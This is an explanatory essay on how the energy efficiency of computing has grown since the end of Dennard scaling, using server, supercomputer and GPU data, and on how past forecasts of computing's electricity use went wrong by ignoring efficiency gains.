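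In their 2006 paper, Dennard and colleagues wrote that fast chips had reached this optimum in the 90-nanometre generation, at a supply of 1 to 1.2 volts. Lowering the supply and threshold voltages further would have increased total power at a given level of performance. Uneven manufacturing also made leakage vary tenfold from chip to chip, equivalent to about 100 millivolts of threshold voltage, so designers had to set thresholds high enough for the leakiest chips. In the paper's model, a chip without this variation could do the same work at the same speed with half the energy.

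Significant current also leaked through the insulator under the gate once it was less than seven atoms thick, according to *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law*, a February 2026 post on the blog The Shape of Code. In 2007 chipmakers switched to insulators such as hafnium oxide, which let transistors keep shrinking. The new insulators did not change how the threshold leakage depends on temperature, so voltage stayed near 1 volt.

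Dennard and colleagues had already noted in their 1974 paper that the switching-off behaviour of a transistor does not scale. They considered dividing the absolute temperature by κ as well, which for κ = 5 would mean running a chip at about 60 kelvin, or −213 °C. They rejected the idea because the cold would also change how easily charges move and upset the rest of the scaling. The essay *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* cites a 1995 guide to scaling by Davari, Dennard and Shahidi, who predicted fairly accurately that leakage would remain manageable until 2004.

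### Scaling at constant voltage

If voltage stays the same, only the fall in capacitance saves energy. Each generation then cuts switching energy to 0.7 of its previous value instead of 0.34, so efficiency gains 0.51 doublings per generation instead of 1.54. With two-year generations, efficiency takes almost four years to double. The table compares this case with full Dennard scaling and with the square-root trend that Dennard, Cai and Kumar found.

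| Voltage after one generation | Switching energy | Power per unit of area, at full clock speed | Doubling time, two-year generations | Doubling time, 2.5-year generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (Dennard scaling) | 0.34 | 1.0 | 1.3 years | 1.6 years |
| 0.84 (square-root trend) | 0.49 | 1.4 | 1.9 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 (constant) | 0.7 | 2.0 | 3.9 years | 4.9 years |

The third column shows why heat became a problem. At constant voltage, a chip that uses all its new transistors at the higher speed produces twice as much heat per unit of area in each generation. To keep power constant, a designer could use half the chip's area and run it 1.4 times as fast. Under full Dennard scaling, the same power would have delivered almost three times the previous generation's performance.

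Measured efficiency doubled about every 2.6 years after 2000, which is slower than full scaling would give but faster than scaling at constant voltage alone would give. Chipmakers continued to lower voltage a little, and they also changed how they designed processors.

### The end of rising clock speeds

Dennard scaling allows clock speed to rise by 43% per generation. Processor makers roughly doubled it each generation instead, according to Borkar and to Horowitz and colleagues. They did this mainly by dividing the work into shorter steps, so that a signal passed through fewer circuits in each clock tick. The National Research Council reports that at the end of the 1980s a tick lasted 60 to 90 times as long as a standard circuit takes to switch, and in 2003–2004 only 12 to 25 times as long.

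Doubling the clock speed used up the savings from smaller transistors. Power per unit of area rose 30-fold in data from Horowitz and colleagues that start in the mid-1980s. Horowitz (2014) attributes the rise both to the fast clocks and to voltage, which did not fall as quickly as Dennard's rules required.

Pushing for speed also required more elaborate designs, which used more energy per instruction. Borkar describes a fast type of circuit that cut delay by 30% but used 50% more power. The National Research Council cites an analysis of Intel processors that removes the effect of better manufacturing. If both were made with the same technology, a Pentium 4 would be about six times as fast as an i486 but use 23 times as much power, or about four times as much energy per instruction. Efficiency still rose in these years, but only because smaller transistors saved more energy than the new designs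 added.

In 1999 Borkar calculated that these trends would raise a leading processor's power use from about 100 watts to about 2,000 watts in 2010 if voltage continued to fall, and to as much as 10,000 watts if it did not. The National Research Council estimated that fans and metal heat sinks can remove only about 130 watts from a chip. Horowitz said in a 2014 talk that desktops and servers reached their limit at around 100 watts in the mid-2000s (reported in Lipsky 2014, *ISSCC Keynote*). With power capped and switching energy falling slowly, designers could no longer keep raising clock speeds.

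### The move to many cores

Processor makers turned to chips with several processors, or cores, each simpler and slower than the fastest design they could build. The Intel analysis shows why this saves energy. In a given technology, power rose with performance to the power of 1.73. If a fast core uses 100 watts, a core designed for half the performance uses:

100 × 0.5^1.73 = 30 watts

Two of the slower cores do as much work as the fast one with 60 watts instead of 100. Three do one and a half times as much work as the fast one on 90 watts.

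Replacing one fast core with several simpler ones saves energy only if programmers can divide a task into parts that run at the same time. The gain is also limited, because a core that is too simple loses speed faster than it saves energy. The National Research Council estimated that simpler cores could reduce energy per instruction by a factor of about ten at most, compared with the fastest single processors. For further gains, designers would need chips specialized for particular tasks. Among chips made with similar technology, the council found specialized chips roughly 1,000 times as efficient as general-purpose processors.

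In 2006 Dennard and colleagues thought that more cores and slightly lower voltages could nearly preserve the old pace. They calculated that, over the two generations from 65 to 32 nanometres, a chip could hold four times as many processors, each about 32% faster, with no increase in total power. That would be 5.3 times as much computing per joule, or a doubling every 1.7 years if each generation took two years. The calculation assumed that engineers would solve uneven thresholds, and the gain also depends on software that keeps every core busy. Ten years later, Koomey and Naffziger wrote in Electronic Design that multiple cores had not been enough to maintain the historical rate.

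### When did the scaling end?

Koomey dates the slowdown to about 2000, while others place the end of Dennard scaling between 2005 and 2007. The dates differ mostly because they are based on different quantities.

| What changed | When | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Supply voltage began to fall more slowly than feature size | 180-nanometre generation for the fastest processors and 130-nanometre for others, about 1999–2001 | Horowitz and colleagues |
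| Peak-output efficiency began to grow more slowly | About 2000 | Electronic Design |
| Leakage in fast chips reached the level where lower voltages no longer helped | 90-nanometre generation, about 2004 | Dennard and colleagues, 2006 |
| Desktop and server chips reached their power limit | Mid-2000s | Lipsky |
| Clock speeds stopped rising | 2007 | *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* |

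These dates are consistent. Efficiency depends on the energy of each switch, so its growth slows as soon as voltage stops falling at the old rate. Clock speed can keep rising as long as chips can run hotter. At constant voltage, the power of a chip of fixed size roughly doubles each generation, so a 30-watt processor would pass 100 watts in a little under two generations, or about four years. That delay would put the end of rising clock speeds in the mid-2000s.

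The blog post that gives 2007 as the end of Dennard scaling also fits curves to the switching energy of transistors. In these curves, the energy falls by 52% a year at first and later by 22% a year, both continuously compounded, so it halves every 1.3 years and then every 3.2 years. The post attributes this slowdown to smaller reductions in voltage, not to the end of rising clock speeds.

The slowdown in computations per kilowatt-hour should be dated from when voltage began to lag, which supports Koomey's choice of about 2000. The evidence for this early date comes mainly from the voltages, since a break a few years later would fit the efficiency data about as well. The efficiency data are too imprecise to identify the exact year, partly because the reference computer changes for machines from 2005 on.

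Moore's law outlasted Dennard scaling, as chipmakers kept adding transistors for years after voltage stalled, even though they could no longer run all of them at ever higher speeds. More recently, transistor counts have fallen behind a doubling every two years, according to data on processors through 2025 reported by Koomey (2026) in *MIT processor database just released*. Longer gaps between generations slow efficiency gains further. At constant voltage, going from two-year to three-year generations would lengthen the doubling time for efficiency from almost four years to almost six, unless better designs made up the difference.

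## How fast has efficiency grown since 2000?

Most estimates of peak-output efficiency since 2000 give a doubling time of between two and three years. “Efficiency's brief reprieve” (Koomey, 2015) put it at 2.7 years, and an article in *Electronic Design* a year later put it at 2.6. Efficiency grows 16-fold in a decade at this pace, compared with 100-fold at the old one, and the gap widens over longer periods. If the 2.6-year rate has held, a computer built in 2026 does about 1,000 times as many computations per kilowatt-hour as one built in 2000. At the old rate of one doubling every 1.57 years, it would do about 97,000 times as many.

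The data behind these figures end in 2016. Evidence for later years, and for machines running below full capacity, comes from server benchmarks, supercomputer rankings and chip data sheets.

### Servers at full load and low load

SPECpower is a server benchmark from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, a non-profit. It runs business software written in Java at ten load levels, from 10% to 100%, and also records the server's power when idle. The results can therefore show both how efficient a server is at full load and how much power it wastes at low load or idle.

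Koomey and Naffziger found that peak-output efficiency doubled every 2.9 years in the SPECpower results for 2009–2016. To measure efficiency in typical use, they divided each server's maximum speed by its power at 10% load, a common level in ordinary businesses. This measure doubled every 1.7 years. Over seven years, efficiency rose about 5-fold at peak output and 17-fold by the typical-use measure.

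Both calculations use the same speed, so the difference between them comes entirely from power. A server's power at 10% load, as a share of its full-load power, must have fallen by a factor of about 3.3. If a typical server drew 60% of its full power at 10% load in 2009, one in 2016 drew about 18%.

In *Energy Efficiency of Servers*, Coroamă, Dumbravă and colleagues (2025) found that server efficiency grew 26% a year in data from 2015 to 2023, doubling every 3.0 years. They wrote the study for a group of governments that cooperate on efficient equipment under the International Energy Agency. They measured efficiency with the SERT 2 rating, which weights the processor at 65%, memory at 30% and storage at 5%, and covers loads from idle to full, so the 26% doesn't describe peak output or typical use alone.

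Individual servers vary widely around this trend. Among servers with more than two processors, the fitted line accounts for only about a third of the variation in SERT 2 scores. The database listed some servers as launched before their chips existed, so Coroamă and colleagues used each chip's release date instead.

Server speed rose faster than efficiency because servers also drew more power. The maximum power of single-processor servers almost doubled between 2017 and 2022. A newer server can do far more work per kilowatt-hour than its predecessor and still use more electricity when busy.

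Uptime Institute (2026) found that the flagship servers of 2025 were up to three times as efficient as those of 2021. The largest gain is equivalent to a doubling every 2.5 years. Gains depended on how busy the servers were, and for AMD's models they were largest at 50–75% utilization.

### Why idle power fell, and why that gain had to run out

In older computers, many parts, such as spare processor cores and disk drives, stayed on while they waited for work. Engineers cut this waste by putting unused parts to sleep. Deeper sleep saves more power but takes longer to wake from, so designers provide several levels, and the machine chooses one based on its recent workload. AMD's "Kaveri" notebook chip managed this with a small controller that took up 0.05% of the chip's computing capability.

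These savings could continue after voltage stopped falling because they did not require transistors that use less energy per switch. Laptop makers wanted longer battery life, and energy standards in many countries limited average power. The typical-use efficiency of AMD's notebooks doubled about every 1.7 years from 2008 to 2016, according to Electronic Design. This figure probably overstates the gain because it relies on the index of maximum speed.

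Savings from cutting idle power eventually run out because idle power cannot fall below zero. The laptop in the earlier example used 60 watt-hours to compute and 490 to idle, at 5 watts. Halving its idle power reduces its total energy use by 45%. Halving it from 1 watt reduces the total by 31%, and halving it from 0.1 watts by only 7%. With no idle power, the laptop would use 60 watt-hours, about a ninth of the original total. From then on, its typical-use efficiency could grow only as fast as its peak-output efficiency.

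Koomey and Naffziger expected this to happen to laptops within about a decade, but they still projected that typical-use efficiency would double every 1.5 years from 2008 to 2020, or eight times in all. At the measured rate of one doubling every 1.7 years, the efficiency of AMD's notebooks had doubled fewer than five times by 2016. To meet the projection, it would have had to double about every 1.2 years from 2016 to 2020, so the projection assumed that progress would speed up shortly before it was expected to run out.

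Server tests can show how much of this gain is left. The table gives results for a server that Coroamă and colleagues picked at random from SPECpower tests published in 2024. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Load | Operations per second per watt | Power, as a share of full-load power |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12,760 | 33% |
| 20% | 20,517 | 42% |
| 50% | 36,486 | 59% |
| 80% | 44,644 | 77% |
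| 100% | 42,730 | 100% |

At 10% load, this server draws a third of its full power. Making it energy-proportional, so that power fell in proportion to load, would raise its efficiency at that load by a factor of about 3.3, or less than two doublings. The server is slightly more efficient at 80% load than at full load. Coroamă and colleagues attribute the steep rise in power at high loads partly to the fans, which work harder as the server heats up.

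The 2024 server in the table does not seem to continue the trend of 2009–2016. In that period, the power servers drew at 10% load fell 3.3-fold as a share of full-load power. That share cannot exceed 100%, so it was 31% or less by 2016, and the 2024 server is no better than that. A single machine is weak evidence, however. In the full sample, the gap between maximum and idle power widened from 2015 to 2023, though rising maximum power could explain that without any progress on idle power.

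Koomey and Naffziger noted that the busy servers of companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon were gaining efficiency at about the full-load rate, which is slower than the low-load rate. As work moves from lightly loaded company servers to large cloud data centres, the full-load trend becomes the more useful one.

### AMD's part in the research

AMD employed Naffziger and, according to Koomey, offered the new data. Koomey also lists AMD as a client of his consultancy. The 2015 projection that peak-output efficiency would keep doubling every 2.7 years until 2020 relied on AMD's plans for its own processors.

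The notebook trend deserves the most caution because it covers one company's products and uses that company's data. A chipmaker also benefits if people believe that efficiency in everyday use is still growing at the old pace. The full-load results are less flattering to the industry, and they agree with other researchers' findings. The SPECpower trends use public benchmark results, so others can repeat the calculation.

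### Supercomputers

Scientific supercomputers are busy most of the time, so their efficiency at peak output is close to their efficiency in actual use. Prieto, Prieto and Escobar (2024), in *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency*, studied machines from 2008 to 2023 and found that maximum efficiency doubled every 2.29 years and performance every 1.85 years. They concluded that efficiency was still growing exponentially, but more slowly than under Koomey's law, where it doubles every 1.57 years. They expected this to continue in the near future.

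An earlier analysis by Koomey, Zachary Schmidt and Naffziger found nearly the same rate for efficiency but a slower one for performance. Koomey writes in *Our analysis of supercomputer efficiency over time* that efficiency doubled every 2.1 years from 2009 to 2019, while the performance of the most powerful machines doubled every 2.3 years. The efficiency rate was the same for the fastest machine, the fastest tenth and the whole TOP500 list. The researchers counted each supercomputer only once, in the year it started operating, because the same machine can stay on the list for years.

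The two studies imply opposite trends in power. If performance doubles every 1.85 years and efficiency every 2.29, a machine's power grows about 7% a year and doubles in just under a decade. The figures from Koomey, Schmidt and Naffziger imply that power falls about 3% a year. The studies cover different periods, and the earlier one ended before any machine reached an exaflop, or 10¹⁸ operations per second. The five machines now at or above that level draw between 16 and 42 megawatts, which is more consistent with rising power.

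Supercomputers may have improved somewhat faster than ordinary servers because many of them switched to accelerators. According to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026), 291 of the 500 machines on the November 2026 list use accelerators. Switching from general-purpose processors to chips specialized for arithmetic saves a lot of energy, but an operator can make that switch only once.

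### The MIT Processor Database

On 17 November 2026, MIT released the Processor Database, a public collection of data on general-purpose processors (CPUs) and graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common accelerators. Koomey and Schmidt had begun collecting CPU data about five years earlier, at first with money from a client at Sony PlayStation who wanted to show engineers recent trends. They later worked with Neil Thompson's group at MIT. MIT's list of steering committee members includes Naffziger of AMD, an Intel engineer and Shekhar Borkar, now at Qualcomm, who warned in 1999 about the growth of leakage.

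Koomey previewed some of the results in a talk on 16 October 2026. The graph he published from the talk shows transistor counts falling behind Moore's law. Converting those counts into a doubling time for computations per kilowatt-hour requires data on power and speed.

Members of the same MIT group had already published efficiency trends for GPUs. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues collected data on 102 NVIDIA chips released from 2007 to 2025. They divided each chip's theoretical peak speed by its rated power and fitted an exponential trend, much as Koomey and colleagues had done for whole computers. The rate depends on the type of arithmetic:

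- For 16-bit arithmetic on the fastest chip of each year, efficiency doubled every 1.57 years.
- For 64-bit arithmetic on chips with many 64-bit units, speed grew 40% a year. Growth per watt was six to eight percentage points lower, which gives a doubling time of about 2.4 years.
- For 64-bit arithmetic on chips with few such units, efficiency doubled only every 5.2 years.

The 16-bit rate is the same as in the original Koomey's law, but the series changes format partway through. NVIDIA's chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used 32-bit speeds for the earlier years. The 64-bit series uses one format throughout, so it is the better one to compare with supercomputers. Its doubling time is 2.4 years, close to that of supercomputers.

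All these rates describe chips at their theoretical peak performance. Many programs spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, and memory bandwidth per watt doubled only every 3.9 years on the fastest chips. The efficiency of a program limited by memory will therefore have grown much more slowly than the arithmetic rates. The rates also use a chip's rated power in place of the power it draws in use.

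### The estimates side by side

The last column of the table shows the gain over ten years if each rate continued for that long.

| Machines | Period | Measure | Doubling time | Ten-year gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers of many kinds (Koomey; Electronic Design) | After 2000 | Full load | 2.6–2.7 years | 13- to 14-fold |
| Servers, SPECpower (Electronic Design) | 2009–2016 | Full load | 2.9 years | 11-fold |
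| Servers, SPECpower (Electronic Design) | 2009–2016 | Typical use, with power at 10% load | 1.7 years | 59-fold |
| AMD notebooks (Electronic Design) | 2008–2016 | Typical use, by index | 1.7 years | 59-fold |
| Servers, SERT 2 (Coroamă and colleagues) | 2015–2023 | Mixed loads | 3.0 years | 10-fold |
| Flagship servers (Uptime Institute) | 2021–2025 | Overall efficiency, best case | 2.5 years | 16-fold |
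| Supercomputers (Koomey) | 2009–2019 | Full load, 64-bit | 2.1 years | 27-fold |
| Supercomputers (Prieto and colleagues) | 2008–2023 | Maximum efficiency | 2.29 years | 21-fold |
| NVIDIA GPUs with many 64-bit units (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | From 2011 | Theoretical peak, 64-bit | About 2.4 years | 18-fold |
| Fastest NVIDIA GPUs (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 2007–2025 | Theoretical peak, 16-bit | 1.57 years | 83-fold |

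Full-load estimates of the doubling time for whole machines range from 2.1 to 2.9 years. The machines of 2000–2009 in the original data give a 95% range of 2.1 to 3.3 years, so all the estimates are compatible with one another. Because they come from different benchmarks and periods, the longer doubling times for servers do not prove that progress slowed again after 2009. But efficiency growth has not returned to its old pace in any of the full-load series that keep the type of arithmetic fixed.

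### A record that has stopped rising

Record efficiency on the Green500 ranking of supercomputers seems to have almost stopped growing. The French machine KAIROS took first place in November 2025 with 73.28 GFLOP/s per watt. It was still first on the June 2026 list from TOP500 and again in November 2026, when the ten most efficient machines all kept their places. The runner-up on the November 2024 list from TOP500 (2024), behind a German machine called JEDI, had already reached 70.9, so the record has risen by at most about 3% in two years. At the rate that Prieto and colleagues found, it would have risen by about 80%.

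Small differences at the top of this ranking mean little. KAIROS is listed at 73 GFLOP/s per watt, but dividing its listed speed by its listed power gives only 66, probably because operators can submit a separate run tuned for efficiency instead of speed. The same calculation also gives 66 for Portage, an American machine in tenth place. None of this explains why no newer machine has beaten the record.

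TOP500 blames a shortage of hardware. Only 27 new systems joined the November 2026 list, the fewest ever, according to TOP500 (2026). In ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026), TOP500 says that the large AI companies are buying up memory and other components, and that technical progress has not slowed. The three most efficient machines also use older chips, all combining NVIDIA's Grace processor with a GPU from its 2022 Hopper generation.

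However, the Green500 record might not have risen even if the list had included more of the newest chips, because it tests 64-bit arithmetic and chipmakers now prioritize formats with fewer bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that NVIDIA's 64-bit speed peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since. They found that AMD's MI355X is 63 times as fast as NVIDIA's B300 in 64-bit arithmetic, although both came out in 2025. AMD rates the MI355X at 78.6 TFLOP/s, which implies about 1.25 TFLOP/s for the B300, or just over 1 GFLOP/s per watt at the B300's rated 1,100 watts.

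Even the MI355X could not set the record at its rated speed and power. Its theoretical peak at 1,400 watts is 56 GFLOP/s per watt, less than KAIROS achieved as a complete machine on a real benchmark. Lux, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee with more than 4,000 of these chips, ranked 14th for speed when it joined the list in November 2026, but was not in the top ten for efficiency. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026) gives Lux's peak speed as 317 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic and 20 exaflops in 8-bit, about 63 times as much.

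The HPL-MxP benchmark shows how much of a modern supercomputer's speed the Green500 leaves out. It lets the machine do most of the calculation in formats with fewer bits and then refine the answer. The table combines speeds and power from Tom's Hardware with the June 2026 mixed-precision results reported by IT-Online. The efficiency column is speed divided by power.

| Supercomputer | 64-bit speed | Power | 64-bit efficiency | Speed-up with mixed precision |
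|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 2.198 EFLOP/s | 42.2 MW | 52 GFLOP/s per watt | 3.6 times |
| El Capitan (US) | 1.809 EFLOP/s | 29.7 MW | 61 GFLOP/s per watt | 9.2 times |
| Frontier (US) | 1.353 EFLOP/s | 24.6 MW | 55 GFLOP/s per watt | 8.4 times |
| Aurora (US) | 1.012 EFLOP/s | 38.7 MW | 26 GFLOP/s per watt | 11.5 times |
| JUPITER Booster (Germany) | 1.0 EFLOP/s | 15.8 MW | 63 GFLOP/s per watt | – |

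LineShine and Frontier are almost equally efficient in 64-bit arithmetic, but LineShine gains much less from mixed precision because it has no accelerators. If El Capitan draws about as much power in the mixed-precision test as in the 64-bit test, its mixed-precision efficiency is around 560 GFLOP/s per watt, far above the Green500 record.

The stalled record is therefore poor evidence that computing in general has stopped becoming more efficient. But scientists whose simulations need 64-bit precision throughout get almost no more computing per kilowatt-hour from the most efficient machine on the list in late 2026 than they did from the best machine of 2024.

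## How did ignoring the trend inflate forecasts of electricity use?

A forecaster who projects the growth of computing but leaves computations per kilowatt-hour at today's level will overstate future electricity use, and the error compounds every year. Suppose demand for computing grows tenfold in five years and 100-fold in ten:

| Assumed efficiency | Electricity use after five years | Electricity use after ten years |
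|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10 times | 100 times |
| Doubles every 2.6 years | 2.6 times | 7.0 times |
| Doubles every 1.6 years | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |

The forecast is too high by a factor equal to the efficiency gain the forecaster left out, no matter how fast demand grows. If efficiency doubles every 2.6 years, that factor is 3.8 after five years and 14 after ten. The machines in use are on average less efficient than the newest models, but their efficiency improves at the same pace as long as owners replace them at a steady rate.

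Forecasts also go wrong for other reasons, and the errors multiply:

total error = error in the starting figure × error in demand growth × error in efficiency growth

The best-known overestimates of computing's electricity use combine several errors, and misjudging efficiency was not always the largest. For example, if a forecast's starting estimate is four times too high, its final figure will also be four times too high, even if it uses the right growth rates for computing and efficiency.

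### Half of the US grid

In May 1999 Forbes published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming" by Peter Huber and Mark Mills. They estimated that the internet used 290 billion kilowatt-hours a year, about 8% of US electricity, and that computers and related equipment of all kinds used about 13%. They thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would use half the grid's electricity within a decade. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (1999) reprints the article with the letters and emails that followed. The Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of a coal-industry association, sponsored part of the research and had Mills as its science adviser. Bryce (2000) reports that George W. Bush used the 8% figure in a campaign speech on energy.

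Huber and Mills wrote that microprocessors had become much better at turning electricity into computations, but that demand was growing far faster. Some of their own examples suggest large efficiency gains. Cisco's newest router handled 16 times as much data as its predecessor on the same power. As evidence of rising power use, they also cited an industry projection that the leading chip would go from 21 million transistors at 400 megahertz on 90 watts to 1.4 billion transistors at 1,800 megahertz on 175 watts in about a decade. But multiplying transistors by clock speed and dividing by watts gives a gain of about 150-fold. That overstates the gain in useful work per watt, since most transistors are idle at any moment, but even a tenth of it would be 15-fold.

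Huber and Mills's article contains no calculation showing how computing's share of electricity use would rise from 13% in 1999 to half in 2009. They put the growth of total electricity use at about 3% a year. At that rate, half of all electricity use in 2009 would have been about five times what they thought computing used in 1999. With efficiency doubling every 2.6 years, demand for computing would have had to grow about 75-fold to use that much electricity, and at the earlier, faster pace of efficiency gains, about 430-fold. Their main evidence for such growth was the claim that web traffic was doubling every three months. According to Koomey (2026), in a set of conference slides titled *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers*, internet traffic was doubling about once a year.

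Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab) concentrated on the starting figure. Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues (1999) reviewed the report behind the article item by item in *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA*. The table shows the five largest items, in terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours) a year.

| Equipment | Mills | Berkeley Lab | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|
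| Mainframes at large web companies | 72 | 5.5 | 19 kW each, including cooling, instead of 250 kW |
| Smaller web servers | 52 | 2.1 | Several websites share one server, and each server uses 0.3 kW instead of 1.5 kW |
| Office PCs | 44 | 7.2 | 200 W for a typical PC instead of 1,000 W, and fewer hours |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 | Based on electricity per minute of calls |
| Home PCs | 31 | 5 | 200 W for a typical PC instead of 1,000 W, and fewer hours |

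Mills had in effect assumed that a typical mainframe drew as much power as a supercomputer with about 500 processors. The researchers measured about 40 watts for a recent PC and put a typical monitor at about 90, so their own figure of 200 watts was generous. Overall, they cut Mills's estimate of the internet's electricity use by a factor of about eight. Koomey (2000), in *Rebuttal to Testimony on ‘Kyoto and the Internet’*, then estimated that all office, telecommunications and network equipment used about 3% of US electricity, including the electricity needed to make it. Huber and Mills's comparable figure was 13%.

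Mills's best defence was a 1995 government survey. By his account, it found that computers in commercial buildings alone used the equivalent of 4% of the national electricity supply. That is hard to reconcile with Koomey's 3% for all computers, but it is much further from 13%. Koomey also pointed out that growth in US electricity sales had slowed from 2.6% a year in 1985–1995 to 2.1% a year afterwards, just as internet use began to grow rapidly.

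The memo explicitly did not address Mills's claims about growth, so the rebuttals mostly corrected the starting figure. If computing had started at 3% and its share had grown as fast as Huber and Mills projected, it would have reached just under 12% of the grid's electricity instead of 50%.

The forecast growth rate was probably too high as well. Koomey (2026), in *New report out today*, puts all computing at about 6% of the world's electricity in 2024, fifteen years after it was supposed to reach half the grid. The US share is higher because the country has so many data centres, but it is still far below half. Underestimated efficiency gains must explain some of the overstated growth, and exaggerated demand explains some too, but no published calculation shows how much each contributed. The starting figure, which was four times too high, was probably a larger problem than the growth rate.

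### Old network figures and new traffic

Analysts ignore the trend more directly when they use outdated efficiency figures. They often estimate the electricity used by a download or a video by multiplying its size in gigabytes by a published figure for kilowatt-hours per gigabyte. In *Electricity Intensity of Internet Data Transmission*, Aslan, Mayers and colleagues (2017) compared 14 studies that give such figures and found that the electricity needed to send a gigabyte over fixed-line networks in developed countries had halved about every two years since 2000.

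Published estimates of the internet's electricity use ranged from 136 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte for 2000 to 0.004 for 2008. Progress explains only part of this range, because the studies also counted different parts of the internet. The highest estimate covered more than the transmission network, which consists of the core network and the lines that connect customers to it. For the transmission network alone, that estimate falls to 7.3. Aslan and colleagues estimate 0.06 for the same equipment in 2015.

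Take an 8.8-gigabyte video game, which the researchers mention as an average size, and suppose someone downloads it in 2015:

| Figure used | Electricity for the download |
|---|---|
| 2000, wider boundary (136 kWh per gigabyte) | 1,200 kWh |
| 2000, transmission network only (7.3) | 64 kWh |
| 2015, transmission network only (0.06) | 0.5 kWh |

An analyst who used the highest figure would be wrong by a factor of about 2,300. Counting more equipment accounts for a factor of 19, and using a 15-year-old figure for a factor of about 120.

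Some researchers adjust old figures, but the adjustment can be too small. Aslan and colleagues describe a 2014 model by Schien and Preist that reduces earlier figures by 12.5% a year, which halves them only about every five years. If the true halving time is two years, a ten-year-old figure updated this way is still about eight times too high.

The same mistake can make a forecast show rapid growth when electricity use will actually fall. Aslan and colleagues cite predictions that internet traffic would triple over the following five years. If efficiency stayed fixed, the networks' electricity use would also triple, but if the electricity used per gigabyte halved every two years, their total use would fall by almost half.

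This trend is related to Koomey's law but concerns moving data instead of computing. Koomey notes that it is faster and explains that data transfer improves through software as well as hardware.

Even up-to-date figures for electricity use per gigabyte can mislead. Operators build networks for peak traffic, and much of the equipment draws about the same power however much data passes through it. Dividing a past year's total electricity use by its total traffic gives a fair average for that year, but one more download adds far less than that average to the network's electricity use.

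### More energy than the world produces

The semiconductor industry's 2015 report *Rebooting the IT Revolution* is best known for a projection in which computing needs more energy than the world produces by about 2040. In a projection that long, the assumption about efficiency can outweigh all the others. From 2015 to 2040, efficiency would rise nearly 800-fold if it doubled every 2.6 years, and about 50,000-fold if it doubled every 1.6 years. Even at the slower rate, a curve that held the energy per operation at its 2015 level would end up hundreds of times too high. Such a curve can show why continued progress matters, but it is a forecast only if progress is expected to stop.

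A wrong starting figure could not produce an error that large. Aslan and colleagues cite estimates that information and communication technology used only 3.9% of the world's electricity in 2007 and 4.6% in 2012. If the share had kept growing at that rate, it would have reached 100% in about 2105. To get there by 2040, the sector's electricity use would have had to grow almost 12% a year faster than the world total, and electricity is only part of the world's energy.

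Efficiency may not keep doubling every 2.6 years until 2040, but long-range forecasters need to justify whatever rate of improvement they assume, even if that rate is zero.

### Eight years of nearly flat electricity use

Electricity use in US data centres roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005. Shehabi (2025), a scientist at Berkeley Lab, recalls in a presentation that the lab asked in its 2007 report whether it would double again by 2011. Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2016) estimated in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that it instead rose 24% between 2005 and 2010 and only 4% between 2010 and 2014.

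The worldwide pattern was similar. Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, measured computing output by the number of "compute instances", or virtual machines running on physical servers. Between 2010 and 2018 this number rose to 6.5 times its original level, while data centres' electricity use rose only 6%, from 194 to 205 TWh. A forecaster who assumed constant electricity use per instance from 2010 onwards would have predicted about 1,260 TWh for 2018.

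*Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (Koomey 2020) reports that the number of physical servers rose 30%. The trade publication Data Center Knowledge reports that electricity use by computing equipment alone rose from 92 to 130 TWh. The rest of the total was overhead such as cooling.

| | 2010 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute instances (2010 = 1) | 1 | 6.5 | 6.5 times |
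| Physical servers (2010 = 1) | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 times |
| Electricity for computing equipment | 92 TWh | 130 TWh | 1.4 times |
| PUE | 2.1 | 1.6 | 25% lower |
| Total electricity | 194 TWh | 205 TWh | 1.06 times |

Electricity use per instance fell about sixfold. Computing equipment contributed a factor of 4.6, and lower overhead, which Koomey's law doesn't cover, contributed a factor of 1.3. If PUE had stayed at 2.1, the same equipment would have needed about 274 TWh in 2018, and total electricity use would have risen 41% instead of 6%.

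The factor of 4.6 is harder to divide up, because the published figures don't separate the contribution of processors from other causes. Koomey reports that servers' energy intensity fell fourfold and that the number of servers per workload fell fivefold. Multiplying the two gives 20, far more than the actual gain, so they must overlap. The fivefold drop reflects virtualization, which lets one server do work that previously occupied several half-idle ones. But a faster server can also host more virtual machines, so better processors contributed to this drop too. The fourfold drop applies to servers as a whole and probably includes savings in idle power.

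For the United States, a counterfactual scenario by Shehabi and colleagues comes closer to an answer. They asked how much electricity data centres would have used from 2010 to 2020 if the industry had stopped making certain improvements in 2010. They froze five things at 2010 levels:

- how busy servers were on average
- how well servers cut their power at low load
- the power of hard disk drives
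- the power of network ports
- PUE

In one scenario, computations per kilowatt-hour improved as normal, but data centres did not benefit from efficiency improvements outside Koomey's law. They needed more than 600 billion additional kilowatt-hours over the decade, compared with the main scenario, in which they used about 70 billion a year, or roughly 700 billion in ten years. The other improvements therefore cut the decade's electricity use by almost half. This estimate is partly a projection, since the data ended in 2014.

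An analyst who knew in 2010 exactly how fast peak-output efficiency was doubling would still have forecast too much electricity use for the following decade, because servers also became busier and data centers used less energy on overhead such as cooling. Some of these additional savings couldn't continue indefinitely, since server utilization can't exceed 100% and PUE, the ratio of a data center's total energy use to that of its computing equipment, can't fall below 1.

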